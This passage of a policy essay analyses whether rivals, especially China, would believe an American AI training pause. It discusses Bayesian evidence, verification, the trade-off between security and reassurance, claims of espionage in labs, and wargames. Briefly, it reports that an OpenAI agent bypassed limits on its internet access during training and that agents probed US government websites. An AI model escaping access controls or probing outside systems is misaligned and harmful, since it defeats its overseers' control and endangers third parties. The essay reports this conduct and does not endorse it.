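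Such an analyst might also assume that the Pentagon has whatever a company has. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research by Jenny Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. This assumption was doubtful for AlphaGo, but it became less so in 2025, when the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

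### Would a sceptic believe a pause?

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access during a training run. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

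An American reader might believe this because admitting it was embarrassing and expensive for OpenAI. A sceptical analyst in Beijing would ask which models counted as the most capable and whether the pause covered work for the government. The analyst would also notice that the pause did not bind OpenAI's competitors.

Suppose this analyst gives the pause a 30 per cent chance of being real. New evidence should change that estimate only if it is more likely to appear when the pause is real than when it is fake. The numbers below are illustrative.

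| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the pause is real | Chance if it is fake | New estimate that the pause is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public statement by the company | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| No new model for three months | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Intercepted messages in which engineers complain of delay | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| A trusted inspector checks the chips' logs | 90% | 10% | 79% |

A company's statement that it has paused training is worthless as evidence, because a company faking a pause would say the same thing. A missed release is only slightly better evidence, since companies delay models for many reasons and a company carefully faking a pause would hold one back. Satellite images would add little, because the chips can serve customers when they stop training, so the data center would still be in use.

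Findings from an inspector the analyst trusted would be the most convincing evidence. Amodei's plan for slowing down called for outside evaluators, according to Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Bloomberg. American evaluators chosen by American companies might satisfy Congress, but a Chinese analyst would want inspectors China had helped choose, or tests both governments had agreed on.

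A pause may not prove that a state is sincere, even if pausing requires a large sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why when it discusses how a state could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power against them. An aggressive state would gladly make a large sacrifice up front if this kept its rivals quiet until it was too strong to stop. A better signal is a deposit that the state gets back only if it keeps its promise. If breaking the promise is worth 100 to the United States, and its rivals have a 50 per cent chance of noticing, the deposit would have to exceed 200. There may be no realistic deposit large enough for a technology that might bring lasting dominance. One president's promise also may not bind the next.

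However, foreign leaders may already be unsure that AI could bring such dominance, or that America would use it to destroy them. If so, modest reassurance from the United States may be enough to keep them from doing something desperate.

The analyst might also doubt that the United States could safely maintain a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause in which the leader's models stay frozen while a follower may cheat. A secret programme that starts later in the pause needs less time to catch up, because the follower has gained research capacity in the meantime. In the worked example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. If a response takes one month to put into effect, that falls to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. Different assumptions would change these dates, but a leader that can't see what the follower is doing would still have more reason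 to end the pause as time passes. A Chinese analyst who knows how little Washington can see of Chinese internal models therefore has reason to expect Washington to end a pause.

### How Chinese sources describe American intentions

In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Someone would ask for this whether they sincerely wanted to slow down without letting a less careful rival overtake them or merely wanted to keep China behind. Chinese officials and state media chose the second explanation.

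According to Vesti.bg, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and cut-throat competition would obstruct the global governance of AI. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and those opposing one both wanted to contain China. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported that experts thought anxiety about China was distorting American policy. As evidence, the article cited President Trump's reply to a question about tighter regulation, in which he said that America was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way.

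The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article that same weekend in a magazine run by China's internet regulator. He wrote that some countries use talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США* (2026), a Russian report based on The Washington Post, quotes a passage about export controls but presents it as a response to the call for a slowdown. Chen may well have written it before Amodei's essay appeared. The article still matters because he runs China's main civilian intelligence service. His analysts may find it easier to report that an American pause is a trick than that it is real, much as American analysts might hesitate to tell Clayton that the race is not close.

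An essay published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes a milder view. It argues that the idea of an "AI race" makes cooperation look like a concession, and recommends small practical steps like those the United States and the Soviet Union took during the Cold War.

None of this reveals what Chinese intelligence tells Xi Jinping. Qi and Chen Qingrui both write for Global Times, which chooses experts who agree with official policy. Vesti.bg reports that Beijing does not want to accept outside limits on its AI development, which may give it another reason to call the slowdown insincere. Still, the scepticism is not simply propaganda, because Chinese readers could see that the companies proposed to slow down while the president refused, and could reasonably conclude that the United States as a whole would not slow down.

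### Security against reassurance

If American agencies succeed in guarding frontier models, as the White House ordered in June 2026, Chinese spies will steal less, but they will also be less likely to see that a laboratory is being careful. Good security hides evidence like the intercepted complaints in the table, which would have doubled the analyst's estimate.

The conflict is worse for some protections than for others.

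| Protection | What it does to a thief | What it does to a rival looking for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how fast data can leave the servers | Slows the theft of parameters a great deal | Hides very little |
| Vet staff and log what they open | Makes an inside theft riskier | Makes it riskier for staff to talk |
| Forbid staff to publish or speak about their work | Protects methods | Hides most signs of a pause |
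| Keep the site and its purpose secret | Makes the site harder to find | May look like preparation for a race |

The first measure, limiting how fast data can leave the building, helps because a model's parameters take up so much space. If a model has two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, copying them under a limit of 10 megabits a second would take about 18 days. A one-megabyte file of test scores would take less than a second. A laboratory could therefore make a model very hard to steal without making it equally hard to find out how good the model is. The limit would also not protect a description of a new training method, which might be as short as the test scores and worth more to a rival than the parameters.

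A laboratory's security staff can't tell what an intruder is after. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that national-security professionals saw a very real possibility that China would watch an American laboratory get close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, quietly sabotage the laboratory's further work, and give the stolen technology to its own companies to finish. With this in mind, an American official would treat even spying limited to test scores as the first stage of an attack. Chinese officials have the same reason for alarm about American spies, especially since CNAS publicly advised Washington to prepare to steal Chinese AGI.

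Hardware has the same ambiguity. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on components made in China, many of which someone could alter for surveillance or sabotage. An engineer who found an altered component might not be able to tell whether it was meant for surveillance or sabotage.

Openness can also frighten a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a war to stop a rival's AI. One is that policymakers without concrete evidence tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But an attack would be more likely if they could see that the rival's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A government would therefore want to show that it is exercising restraint without revealing how capable its AI is. This is difficult because records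 that prove a laboratory has paused its best model may also show how good that model is.

### The claim that China is already inside

The conflict between security and reassurance would be different if Chinese spies already had good access to American AI laboratories. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, wrote in April 2025 that all the frontier American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. They thought other countries had probably got in too. Insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the parameters of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his laboratory was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

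Harris and Harris based their report on a year of research and more than 100 interviews, mostly with people they do not name. They spoke to AI researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, special forces operators and lawyers. Many of these people could judge how easy it would be to break into a laboratory, but far fewer would know whether Chinese intelligence had done it. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated the company, but added that he was guessing and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

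The public cases that Harris and Harris cite are more solid but narrower. A former Google engineer stole the company's AI secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers tried to get into OpenAI employees' accounts by sending them deceptive emails. Harris and Harris also point out that many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through their families. This is a reason for concern, but not evidence that any particular person is a spy.

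An analyst needs a lot of evidence to be almost certain about every laboratory at once. American intelligence analysts use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95 per cent. If there were five laboratories and the evidence about each were separate, an analyst would need to be 99 per cent sure of each one to be 95 per cent sure of all five. The Washington Times wrote that Gladstone had "uncovered" the penetration, although Gladstone had inferred it from interviews.

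Chinese companies' behaviour gives another reason for doubt. If they had the parameters of the best American models, they would have little need to collect those models' answers through fake accounts, and their own models might not be four to eight months behind. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself to avoid revealing the theft. Chinese intelligence has quite likely had some access to at least one leading laboratory, but nobody has publicly shown that it has penetrated them all.

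Harris and Harris also wrote that the Chinese government might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government did. That is harder to believe now that CAISI has tested unreleased American models.

If they are right about the penetration, Beijing could have verified OpenAI's pause for itself. As a remedy, they propose a new, highly secure data centre for a national superintelligence project, combined from the start with operations that disrupt "similar projects by adversaries". The project would be much harder to steal from, but Chinese officials would lose sight of American progress just as they learned that the project was also meant to sabotage their own.

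### Evidence from simulation games

Governments rarely reveal how they respond to a rival's secrecy, so researchers have studied it through role-playing games. In 2024 the facilitators of one AI race game reported on 43 sessions they had observed over four years. Players of every kind tried to accumulate researchers, computing power and data. When a player lost its supply of chips, its AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the game became less stable. The facilitators also named cybersecurity as a recurring theme. Their report is based on impressions, so it doesn't establish how often players stole from each other or hid their work for fear of theft.

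RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants discuss an acute crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the sessions that used a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. This agrees with the formal models, in which a race is usually more dangerous when winning it is more decisive. But someone who believes that coming second means permanent defeat is almost bound to recommend bold action, so the result is better evidence of how the players reasoned than of what a president would do.

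Such games can prove very little about real governments. Players risk nothing, finish in hours or days, and know that a crisis is coming. The organisers decide how likely a theft is to succeed and how much it helps, so players who steal often may only be responding sensibly to the rules. If Americans or Europeans play the Chinese leaders, the game shows what those players expect China to do, and their expectations may be wrong in ways that better intelligence is meant to correct.

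A game could still test whether the accuracy of a group's information about its rival's progress affects how often it skips safety tests, which historical evidence has not settled. The organisers could run the same scenario many times, give half the groups an accurate estimate of that progress and the other half a vague one, and count how often each group skipped its tests.
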